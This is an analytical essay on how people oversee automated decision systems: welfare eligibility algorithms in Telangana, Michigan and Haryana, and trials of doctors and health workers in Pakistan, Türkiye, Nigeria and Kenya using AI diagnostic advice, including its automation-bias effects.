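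Telangana excludes households that own a four-wheeled vehicle, so the rules required a rejection once the car was in Syed Ali's profile. The false match explains the 2021 decision, but it is less clear whether it also explains the 2016 cancellation.

An official with no training in AI could have seen this mistake by visiting the home, a slum household supported by a rickshaw puller. Of the four kinds of gap an operator can have, the gaps in authority and information mattered here. According to The Reporters' Collective, officials eventually accepted that the car was not his, then gave another reason for refusing the card. Bee and at least four other women went to the Telangana High Court, which in November 2023 found two of the petitioners eligible. They still had to wait for the state to issue new cards.

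### How many cancellations came from the software

In June 2020 the state's civil supplies department told the High Court that it had cancelled 1,861,171 ration cards since 2014. The yearly figures in The Caravan's *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana's poor of food rations amid lockdown* (2020) show that 1.17 million of them, or 63%, were cancelled in 2014, before Samagra Vedika existed. Samagra Vedika could therefore have caused at most about 690,000 of the cancellations, including up to 521,000 in 2016, the year it began.

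The true number is lower, because the department also cancelled cards for reasons unrelated to matching names. The state applied 17 tests, which covered cars, deaths, migration, government jobs and cancelled identity numbers. In 2017 the department cancelled the card of Mohammad Ahmad Khan, an embroiderer in Hyderabad, saying nobody had used it for six months. Khan said the family had tried, but the shop's reader recognised only his youngest son's fingerprints. The department replied that every shop had an iris scanner for such cases, and Khan said his shop had none.

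False matches would do the most harm in the tests for car and property ownership. A district officer in Hyderabad told The Siasat Daily that cards in the city were rejected for these two reasons. The state had cancelled about 163,000 cards there between 2016 and 2022. Some of those families presumably did own cars. The stated reason for a cancellation shows which test a family failed, but someone would have to check the underlying vehicle or tax record to find out whether the software had matched the right person.

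S.Q. Masood, a Hyderabad activist, challenged the cancellations in court. In May 2020 the High Court told the department to reissue cards it had cancelled without notice, but two of the cardholders in the case were still waiting in August. The High Court later dismissed the case because the pandemic lockdown had ended. On 27 April 2022, in *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana* (2022), the Supreme Court of India ordered field verification of all cards cancelled under the central government's 2016 directives. It also told the state's chief secretary to explain what checks officials had made before cancelling cards. The News Minute reported that Masood's lawyer had blamed a computer algorithm, but the order does not mention software. The court was concerned that 1.9 million cardholders had lost their cards without a hearing. That total includes cancellations since 2014, so the recheck may not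 have covered everyone in it.

The reported results are patchy. The Reporters' Collective counts over 15,000 people wrongly denied food, using data up to July 2022. Parasa (2024), a fact-checker, cites a newspaper report that officials restored about 983 cards after verification. That figure may cover only Medchal district, where the state had cancelled 95,040 cards. If so, about 1% of the cancelled cards proved valid. Masood told South First that the chief secretary had said a million people reapplied.

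The 15,000 would be less than 1% of all the cancelled cards, but it is better read as a minimum. It dates from three months after the order, and some families will have moved or given up before an official came. Hyderabad planned to recheck its 163,000 cards in 15 days, or nearly 11,000 a day, which left little time for each household. A recheck that finds a family eligible also does not show whether a false match, a fingerprint reader or a clerk caused the mistake. Shrivastava (2024), in *How We Investigated Welfare Algorithms in India (Part I)*, describes having to piece together even the total number of errors from jumbled court and assembly data.

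### What officials could see and change

For *How We Investigated Welfare Algorithms in India (Part II)*, Tapasya (2024) interviewed state and local officials in three states. The officials saw the system's decision on a web portal and followed it without cross-checking. If the software marked someone ineligible, the state stopped the benefit centrally, and local officials looked at the case only if the person complained. Some officials told The Reporters' Collective that they trusted the software because "people lie and hide their wealth".

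This resembles automation bias, but the journalists also report that officials had instructions to follow decisions they did not understand. An official who believes the software and one who is not allowed to contradict it will both reject the same family, so it is impossible to tell from the number of wrong rejections which problem an office has. Training might help the official who believes the software, but the other needs permission to act.

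Some officials in Telangana could correct mistakes after a card had been cancelled. One official told The Caravan anonymously that cardholders who came to the office and proved they were genuine received a new card. The department said it had restored cards to two of the four people named in Masood's petition. The same official admitted that the department had not sent the notices required by law, because it was "not practical" with hundreds of thousands of cancellations, so people learned at the ration shop that they had lost their cards.

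If officials review only the cases that someone disputes, their catch rate is at most

*c* = (share who learn of the decision) × (share of those who complain) × (share of those complaints that succeed)

With invented figures of 80%, 40% and 50%, *c* is their product, 16%. Better-trained staff could raise only the third figure. A notice that gave the reason for the cancellation would raise the first and probably the second.

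The department did not hold the code for the matching software, which was supplied by Posidex Technologies, an Indian company. Officials refused requests made for the code under India's Right to Information Act because it belonged to the company. The act allows disclosure of trade secrets when a larger public interest warrants it, but according to Amnesty International, the officials did not consider whether one did. Masood told South First that the civil supplies department had said the IT department was responsible for the work. He went to the company to ask how accurate the software was and got no satisfactory answer. After repeated requests, state officials rushed a reporter through a slide presentation and would not let her keep a copy.

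Amnesty International tried to measure the errors itself. It planned to buy access to EntityMatch, the general Posidex product on which Samagra Vedika is based, and feed it invented records to see which ones the software would merge. Amnesty gave up after a year because the price was too high. Even a successful test would have covered only the standard product, whose settings may differ from those of Telangana's version.

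Posidex answered neither Amnesty International nor The Reporters' Collective. Jayesh Ranjan, the state's IT secretary, defended the system to South First, saying that it filtered out up to 95% of spurious applications, compared with 84% before. He also said that officials personally verified cases where the software missed a genuine applicant, and that Al Jazeera had found only one such case. But the 95% figure does not measure how many genuine applications the software rejects. Suppose 100,000 of a million applications are spurious, and the software rejects 95,000 of those plus 5% of the genuine ones. It then turns away 45,000 eligible people, and nearly a third of its rejections are wrong. The state would also have to publish the number of false rejections before anyone could judge the system.

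### Michigan's fraud findings

A more serious documented failure happened in a high-income country, in the US state of Michigan. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify people who had lied to get benefits and to set their penalties. Until August 2015 the system could decide a case with no human involvement. The penalties were four times the amount in question, the highest in the United States. Government Technology reports that the agency collected them by taking wages and tax refunds.

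The agency first re-examined 22,427 of the findings and concluded that 20,965, or 93%, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). After a member of Congress demanded a full review, the agency checked every unappealed finding and reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The approximate counts and combined share below are calculated from the agency's percentages.

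| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Both groups | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The agency said that in most of the reversed fraud findings, people had received too much money but had not intended to cheat. Other findings came from a mistake in arithmetic, which the agency had explained three months earlier in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency averaged them over all 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first eight weeks, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other five, would appear to have earned $500 in each week of the claim, so a truthful report of no earnings would look false.

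By May 2017, the agency had reviewed half of the investigator cases, and this averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals among them. Staff had worked on those cases, so adding more staff would not have been enough while they followed the same rule. The lower reversal rate in the investigator group may mean that people caught some errors. It may also mean that the computer referred a different kind of case to them, since the cases were not assigned at random.

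The backlog of appeals was an earlier sign of trouble, peaking at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to a state audit reported by the local television station FOX 17 (2016). Records described by Government Technology show that officials should have known of a data problem more than a year before they stopped the automated decisions. The agency kept MiDAS but required a person to verify each fraud finding, and a 2017 court agreement made the reforms binding.

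In Michigan, too, dependence on a vendor made the software hard to change. Responding to a later audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) said that this dependence and its ageing system had limited its ability to make necessary changes. The agency had been able to stop the automated decisions, but eight years later it still struggled to alter the software.

### Whether poverty explains the failures

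Michigan's experience shows that an office can lose control of its software even if it isn't poor. In both Michigan and Telangana, the state acted first and left people to object afterwards. The US court order in the Michigan case described people forced to pay "without the opportunity to present exculpatory evidence" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2023). The Supreme Court of India had considered much the same complaint from Telangana.

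Money and institutions seem to have mattered more for the repair. Michigan reviewed 62,784 cases, gave reasons for many of the reversals and began refunding $20.8 million. It later agreed to pay another $20 million to people it had wrongly accused, and a court gave final approval in January 2024. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts their number at about 3,000, or roughly $6,700 each before any fees. Their redress still came more than eight years after the automated decisions ended.

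Haryana, a state in northern India, had a similar failure with its own family database. Its chief minister admitted that 44,050 of the 63,353 pensioners removed through the database (also about 70%) were eligible. Some had lost their pensions because the database listed them as dead, and in 2022 a 102-year-old man held a mock wedding procession to prove he was alive. *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025) reports that officials cited intellectual property when they refused to release the code, which a private start-up had written.

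Missing authority and missing checks explain these cases better than poverty alone does. The cases are weak evidence of how often such failures happen, because journalists and courts examined these systems after people had been harmed. A fair test would also include welfare offices that could overrule their software and had no trouble with it, but news reports rarely cover those offices.

### Visits before cancellation

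In early 2024 Telangana was still using Samagra Vedika to assess applications for new ration cards. It has since added more human checks. The Siasat Daily's *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door* reports that officials now visit homes to verify new applications, checking details such as vehicles and electricity bills. By July 2025 the state had issued more than 560,000 new cards in one drive, South First reported.

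Telangana also began visiting some households before cancelling their cards. The Siasat Daily's *Telangana minister orders quick action on fake, old ration cards* reports that the central government flagged 96,240 cards in the state as suspicious in 2025, and that the state's civil supplies minister told district officials to give priority to checking them in person. Hyderabad News Hunt's *76,842 ration cards to be cancelled after ground-level verification* describes the outcome of a six-month inquiry into people who had not collected their grain. If both reports concern the same list, about a fifth of those flagged kept their cards. Khan had lost his card in 2017 on grounds of non-use, and an official who visits in such a case can at least ask whether the fingerprint reader works.

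A visit can also show that a family has no car. But unless someone corrects the profile or changes the threshold, the next records search may well produce the same false match.

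## Trained doctors in Pakistan and wrong advice from a chatbot

Doctors are better placed to overrule a system than the welfare officials in Telangana were. They have studied medicine, they can check the patient's symptoms and test results, and they are usually free to ignore a chatbot. A group at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) studied doctors in three randomised trials in Pakistan, a lower-middle-income country where specialists are scarce. Every participant had taken a course on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and had learned how such systems fail.

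In each trial, a doctor has about 75 minutes for up to six written cases. For each case, the doctor lists three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against them, picks the most likely one, and names up to three next steps. Reviewers who do not know the doctor's group then mark the answers. *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025) gives at most two points for the final diagnosis. Most of the score depends on the rest of the doctor's reasoning, so a score of 43% does not mean that the doctor got 57% of the diagnoses wrong.

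### Doctors with and without GPT-4o

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2026) reports the first trial, which randomly assigned 60 licensed doctors to work with or without GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Both groups could also use conventional resources. Among the 58 doctors who finished, those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average and those without it scored 42.6%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

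GPT-4o working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. But according to LUMS, the doctors outscored the model in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, the computer scientist who led the study, said these cases involved warning signs and context that the model seemed to have missed.

All the doctors in the Lahore trial took the training, so the trial cannot support the Lahore group's conclusion that AI education is critical. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier American trial in which 50 doctors had no such course and access to GPT-4 made almost no difference. Their median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. But doctors with AI scored fairly close together in the two trials, at 71% in Pakistan and 76% in the United States. Scores without AI differed more,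 at 43% and 74%, and doctors who start lower have more to gain from a good adviser whether or not they have taken a course. The trials also used different models and may have used different cases.

The Lahore result deserves more attention than it has received. Sánchez, whose review was based on searches in July and August 2026, described the American trial as the only randomised one on open-ended diagnosis, although *Nature Health* had published the Lahore trial by April.

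### Errors in three of six cases

In the second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2026), the group gave 44 doctors six cases and the option of opening a GPT-4o recommendation for each. The doctors had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what the models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Half the doctors were offered unaltered recommendations, while for the other half the researchers had planted a clinically significant error in three of the six. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle, but of a kind that trained doctors should be able to identify.

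Doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9%, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points, with a confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. On the final diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the doctors did as well as the comparison group on the other three, the errors lowered their scores by about 28 points per flawed case. Not all of them saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. If the errors didn't affect the rest, the loss among those who consulted it was closer to 40 points per flawed case.

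The wrong advice probably hurt some answers badly and others hardly at all. If every flawed case had scored 28 points lower, the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread, would have risen from about 20 points to about 24, but it was 30.5. One would expect this wider spread if some doctors followed the wrong advice and others rejected it or never opened it.

### A traffic light beside the advice

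In June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues posted *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which tested a way to help doctors judge the advice. This time 72 trained doctors worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and all of them received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors saw only the advice. The others also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, plus a percentage rating and a red, orange or green light for each recommendation.

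Three language models from different developers produced the ratings. In the plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered, each model rates its confidence in the recommendation, and the average sets the colour of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90% and the three ratings are 95%, 85% and 60%. The average is 80%, so the doctor sees a red light and has a reason to check this case more carefully than others.

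Doctors who had the cues scored 7.6 points higher. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be very small or quite large. The doctors received both cues together, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The gain could have come partly from cases with sound recommendations, if the cues made doctors more willing to accept them. If the whole gain came from cases with flawed recommendations, it was about 15 points per flawed case. That is roughly half as much as such errors lowered scores in the second trial, though the two trials used different models and different doctors.

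A more serious doubt is that the researchers inserted the mistakes themselves, so a rating model could detect one by knowing the right answer. A model's own mistakes may be harder to detect, because models trained on similar material can share a misconception. One of the three planned raters was GPT-5.1, which had also written the advice and might well approve its own error. The traffic light therefore needs a trial on mistakes that models make on their own before a hospital relies on a green signal.

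### The missing comparison groups

None of the three trials measures the effect of AI literacy training, because none includes untrained doctors. A 14-point loss could have occurred whether the course had no effect or halved a loss that would otherwise have been 28 points. To find out, researchers would need four groups, with trained and untrained doctors each split between sound and flawed advice. To estimate the effect of training on the loss as precisely as the second trial estimated the loss, they would need about four times as many doctors, or 176.

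The second trial also lacks a group without AI. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), another registration of the trial, gives both groups access to GPT-4o's advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice. By the estimate above, they scored about 57% on the flawed cases. If they would have scored 43% alone, as the unaided doctors in the first trial did, even the flawed recommendations helped them, perhaps because a recommendation with the wrong diagnosis can still suggest sensible next steps. If they would have scored 74%, like the American doctors, the advice lowered their scores by about 17 points. The difference matters most where a doctor has no specialist to call, since working without the chatbot may be the only alternative.

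Other research suggests that wrong AI advice can do real damage. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated study that did measure how 223 health professionals performed without AI. Their accuracy fell significantly below that baseline when the AI gave them wrong recommendations.

The trials also had to use far more errors than a good system makes. With errors in half the cases, a few dozen doctors are enough to detect an effect, but the resulting average is a poor estimate of harm in a hospital. If a system gave flawed advice in 5% of cases and each flawed case lowered the score by 28 points, the average loss would be 1.4 points, far less than the first trial's gain of 27.5. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports how often AI help misled pathologists when no errors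 were planted. In 5,264 readings of lung tissue, they corrected an initial mistake in 9.1% and were misled by a wrong AI answer in 0.2%. The second figure is low partly because the system was seldom wrong, so it does not show that pathologists are hard to mislead. An average can also hide serious harm, since a single missed emergency may outweigh many small improvements.

Finally, the trials used written cases rather than real patients. The relevant facts are already on the page, and the doctor cannot ask another question or notice that somebody looks much sicker than the notes suggest. The doctor also has twelve minutes for each case and no other patients waiting. A real consultation offers more chances to discover a mistake but less time to use them, so the loss in practice could be smaller or larger than in the trials.

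### Whether doctors should be more suspicious

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) dispute what the second trial shows in a reply published in the same issue of the journal *NEJM AI*. They argue that the doctors did worse because they were given wrong information, as people ordinarily do when misinformed, and that teaching doctors to be uniformly suspicious of AI is the wrong remedy.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice but attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. The Lahore trial had no group that received the planted errors from a colleague or a textbook, so it cannot show that doctors place too much trust in chatbots in particular. Some of the doctors may also have known too little medicine to recognise the errors. If so, they were misinformed rather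 than biased, and would need medical knowledge more than a warning about chatbots.

Evidence on the second part comes from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries answer exam-style questions alone, then look at a model's answer with its citations and decide whether to change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The counts behind these percentages show where the doctors still went wrong:

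| Situation before the doctor saw the advice | Decisions | What the doctors did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right | 171 | Adopted the right answer in 110, missed it in 61 |
| Doctor right, model wrong | 48 | Kept the right answer in 31, gave it up in 17 |

These doctors therefore lost more than three times as many correct answers by ignoring good advice as by following bad advice. If they had been half as willing to change their minds, they would have avoided eight or nine harmful changes and lost 55 helpful ones. In the oversight formula's terms, the counts imply that the doctors caught about 34% of the model's errors and rejected about 10% of its correct answers. The model alone was right about 87.5% of the time, more often than the doctors who had its advice.

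The case against general suspicion depends on the model being right most of the time. In the second Lahore trial, half of the recommendations given to one group were flawed, so a doctor in that group who distrusted all of them would have lost much less than with a mostly accurate model. Doctors in clinics often do not know which situation they are in, so hospitals have reason to measure a system's error rate on their own patients before telling staff how far to trust it.

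Doctors need a way to tell which answers to doubt, and the traffic light is one attempt at this. Citations, which doctors also use to check advice, can make bad advice more convincing. When the model was wrong and the doctors had first answered correctly, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions where no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. Part of this difference may be because doctors judged a citation more favorably once the model's answer had persuaded them.

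### Subject expertise as protection

If catching errors depends on subject expertise, as the oversight formula implies, experts should resist bad advice better than novices. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which Sánchez describes, tested this on 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

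*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment with 20 radiology residents (doctors training to be specialists) in Türkiye, an upper-middle-income country. The residents read 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. There were two versions of every report, one with a reasonable estimate and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points, and each resident saw only one version of each report. The figures below show the share of cases in which the residents recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy, and the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

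| Readers | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Radiologists, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Residents, years 1 to 3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Residents, years 4 and 5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |

In the mammography experiment, experts did noticeably better than novices only when the suggestions were wrong. A hospital that checked its staff only while the system was working well could easily conclude that it no longer needed its most experienced readers.

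Bad advice barely reduced the senior residents' accuracy, while very experienced radiologists lost nearly half of their correct ratings. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. The residents read descriptions of the findings instead of having to find them in an image, and the wrong estimates were far off. When the estimate was wrong, the senior residents' median confidence in it fell from 5 to 1 on a five-point scale, while that of the junior residents fell only from 4 to 3. The radiologists had to interpret actual mammograms, with advice from a system that had just been right ten times in a row. Expertise seems to protect best against bad advice when experts can easily see the evidence against it.

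The worst result in the Turkish study came from cancers that the AI rated as lower-risk. Junior residents recommended the right step in 23 of 25 cancer cases when the AI's estimate was reasonable, but in only 12 of 25 when it was wrong. In 19.4% of the decisions where residents classified the findings correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still followed the AI.

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues found that the odds of following a wrong estimate were about 90% lower for senior residents. With ten residents in each group, that figure is very uncertain. The residents were also not randomly assigned to their level of training. The senior ones had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, but they also had more years of general practice, and some weaker trainees may have dropped out before reaching that level. Neither experiment shows how the readers would have done without AI, so some of the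 accuracy under "right advice" may have come from the advice.

Expertise protects less well when an AI fails to flag a problem. In another study in Sánchez's review, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The readers were qualified and doing their usual task, but the researchers had deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors.

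Experts may also be harder to help when the system is right. Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, reports that highly trained experts, including doctors, have the strongest tendency to override better advice from an algorithm. The breast-imaging experiments could miss this problem because they measured whether readers resisted bad advice. They had no results for readers working without the system, so they couldn't show whether good advice helped.

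Current evidence supports subject expertise more strongly than AI literacy as protection against wrong advice, but it comes from small comparisons between people who also differ in other ways, and AI literacy has not been fairly tested. Expertise also takes much longer to acquire. A hospital in Lahore could fit a 20-hour AI literacy course into a few weeks of evenings, while the residents who resisted the wrong estimates were in their fourth or fifth year of specialist training.

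Hospitals that already have such experts could lose some of the benefit. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who examined the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, the doctors' detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced AI detection to 22.4% in the three months afterwards. A change in the mix of patients could explain part of the drop.

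## Health workers in Nigeria and Kenya with an AI adviser

The doctors in the Lahore trials had medical degrees and worked on written cases. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, patients with ordinary complaints see health workers with less training. The region has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in the mostly rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Researchers in Nigeria and Kenya, both lower-middle-income countries, have studied whether an AI adviser helps these health workers with real patients.

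*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied community health extension workers in Kano, a large city in northern Nigeria. These workers take a three-year diploma that concentrates on outreach, prevention, basic treatment, maternal health and referral. They generally work under a nurse or physician, but may be the main provider in an understaffed rural clinic. Kenya's clinical officers complete three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship, and can then diagnose and prescribe on their own. In Kano, the worker finished a plan and then asked the AI for comments. The later version of the Kenyan system checked the officer's notes in the background and raised an alert when it found a problem.

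### Two plans for each patient in Kano

The Kano study took place in two private clinics run by EHA Clinics and covered 660 visits between January and May 2025. At each visit, one of 21 health workers examined the patient and wrote a note with a diagnosis, tests and treatment. The clinic's records system sent the note to a language model, with instructions to comment as a supervising physician would and to suggest only tests that the clinic could do. After reading the comments, the worker wrote a second plan. A physician then examined the same patient from scratch and provided the actual treatment, so the AI could not affect anyone's care. Later the physician rated the worker's two plans without knowing which one was written after the AI's comments.

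Each patient had two plans from the same worker, so differences between patients or workers could not distort the comparison. The physician also knew things about the patient that the worker might never have asked about. In the first weeks, an error in the records system always showed physicians the earlier plan first, so for the ratings Abaluck and colleagues used only visits after they had fixed the error.

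After reading the AI's comments, the workers changed the prescriptions in 54% of visits, the diagnosis in 41% and the tests in 33%. They reported that the AI had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. The physicians found little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the first plans, and the AI's comments lowered that share by about one percentage point, well within the margin of error. The share of plans that lacked a medicine the patient needed fell by 2.5 points, and the share that lacked a needed instruction fell by 2.2 points. But the number of useless tests rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

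Laboratory results give a check that does not depend on the physicians' opinions. The research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered the tests. The table shows how many of the patients found to have each condition would have been tested for it under each plan.

| Condition | Patients with a positive result | Test in worker's first plan | Test in worker's revised plan | Test in physician's plan |
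|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Anaemia | 49 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The revised plans included 27 more anaemia tests, which found one more case, and 15 more urine tests, which also found one more case and might be worth the money at 50 cents each. They included a net 30 fewer malaria tests and found one fewer case. In that case, the AI had told the worker to make sure the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

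The physicians missed nearly all the anaemia too, and six of the 15 malaria cases, so their plans are an imperfect standard. But they got similar results with far fewer tests, ordering 147 malaria tests compared with 364 in the workers' first plans.

### Choosing among the AI's recommendations

The AI recommended an average of 3.75 changes per patient. Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, compare each one with the physician's plan. Following the recommendations would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's in 53% of cases, moved it further away in 35%, and had no clear effect in the rest. The workers followed about a third of the recommendations, including 37% of those that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away.

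The workers rejected 66% of the unhelpful advice and 63% of the helpful advice, which is barely better than choosing at random. They showed some judgment about prescriptions, following 52% of the helpful recommendations and 35% of the unhelpful ones, but little about laboratory tests, where they followed 48% and 45%. Across prescriptions and tests together, they adopted 0.43 helpful changes and 0.37 unhelpful ones per patient. These nearly cancel out, which probably explains why the many revisions produced little improvement.

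Before the study, the researchers told the workers that the AI might be wrong and that they should adopt only advice they agreed with. This warning did not give them a way to tell which advice was wrong. The workers reported an AI error in only 0.5% of visits, but 56% of those who answered an exit survey said that the AI sometimes made errors. They may have underreported errors because each report required a written explanation.

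Some of the bad advice came from incomplete notes. When Abaluck and colleagues replaced the worker's account of the symptoms with the physician's and ran the model again, its recommendations about tests improved, but those about prescriptions hardly changed. The model still made more than one recommendation per patient that departed from the physician's plan. A worker who takes a better history will therefore get somewhat better advice from the same model, but will still have to sort good advice from bad.

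### Why readers of the notes saw more improvement

Three academic doctors from Kano reviewed the written records of 59 of the patients, two to each case. By their ratings, 63% of the first plans had an error, and the AI's comments cut that share by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same patients found errors in 93% of the first plans and a drop of only 4 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers had picked cases with serious errors or large changes, so these figures don't describe the typical patient.

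A reviewer can judge a plan only against the record. If the worker never asks about a symptom, the note can look consistent without it, and an AI that reads the note can make the plan match it more closely without making the plan more suitable for the patient. In Kano, the reviewers also had the physician's note, which should have exposed some of these gaps, so missing information is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

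Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI often prompted the worker to act on it, and the reviewers gave these prompts more credit than the physicians did. The physicians may have doubted that a patient who had come about something else would keep taking blood pressure tablets. The clinics' priorities may also have mattered, because the model's instructions described high blood pressure as a low priority unless the patient had signs of severe heart disease. The reviewers had more training and may have been right about the long-term risk, but nobody followed the patients long enough to find out.

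### Penda's AI Consult

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu, staffed mainly by clinical officers. In February 2024 it introduced AI Consult, which at first gave advice only when an officer clicked a button. Officers used it in 4% of visits at the start and 47% eight months later, according to *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, which drew on interviews and focus groups with 42 staff. The evaluation warns that overconfident people will not use a tool that gives advice only on request. For example, an officer who is sure of a wrong diagnosis would see no reason to click the button.

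Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025. The new version sends the notes to GPT-4o whenever the officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis. A green tick means the model found no problem, and a yellow bell means there is advice the officer can choose to read. A red alert is a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before going on but does not have to follow.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which an AI tool worked well. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The tool showed a yellow alert about his fast heart rate. Njeri listened to his heart, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The alert was useful because Njeri could use a stethoscope and knew what the sound might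 mean.

### Fewer errors after coaching

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 57 officers who had the new version with 49 who did not, over nearly 40,000 visits. Penda randomly chose which officers in each clinic got it. Physicians who did not know about the tool then rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that without the tool, about 35% of visits had a diagnostic error and 57% a treatment error.

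The first month's results looked much less promising. Officers had been trained to use the tool, but they left serious alerts unresolved almost as often as colleagues whose alerts the software recorded but did not display. Diagnostic errors were only 6% lower and treatment errors 4% lower, and both differences could have been due to chance. Penda's quality team read the alerts, found most of them sound, and began what Korom and colleagues call "active deployment".

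Respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits to the officers and coached them individually. Clinical leaders went through real cases in which an officer had acted on an alert. Penda also tracked the share of each officer's visits that ended with a red alert still active, and told officers how they ranked against their peers. Some were surprised by how low they ranked. Some officers had been writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, too late for advice about the prescription, so coaches taught them to write during the visit. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

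The improvement is good evidence that a short introduction to the tool was not enough, but coaching may not have been the only cause. During the first month, Penda also fixed slow responses and adjusted the alerts, and it did not include a comparison group that had the improved software without coaching.

The officers also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the AI's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and hardly changed in the other group. This is the opposite of what one would expect from deskilling, at least over eleven weeks. Some of the drop may have come from officers learning what to write in a note to avoid a red response.

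The same doubt applies to the error rates, because the physicians rated written records, as the academic doctors did in Kano. By the end, notes in the AI group were about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. *Editor's Pick*, a comment on the study from the University of California, San Francisco, suggests that unusually high starting error rates and a non-standard measure of diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians and employed several of the researchers.

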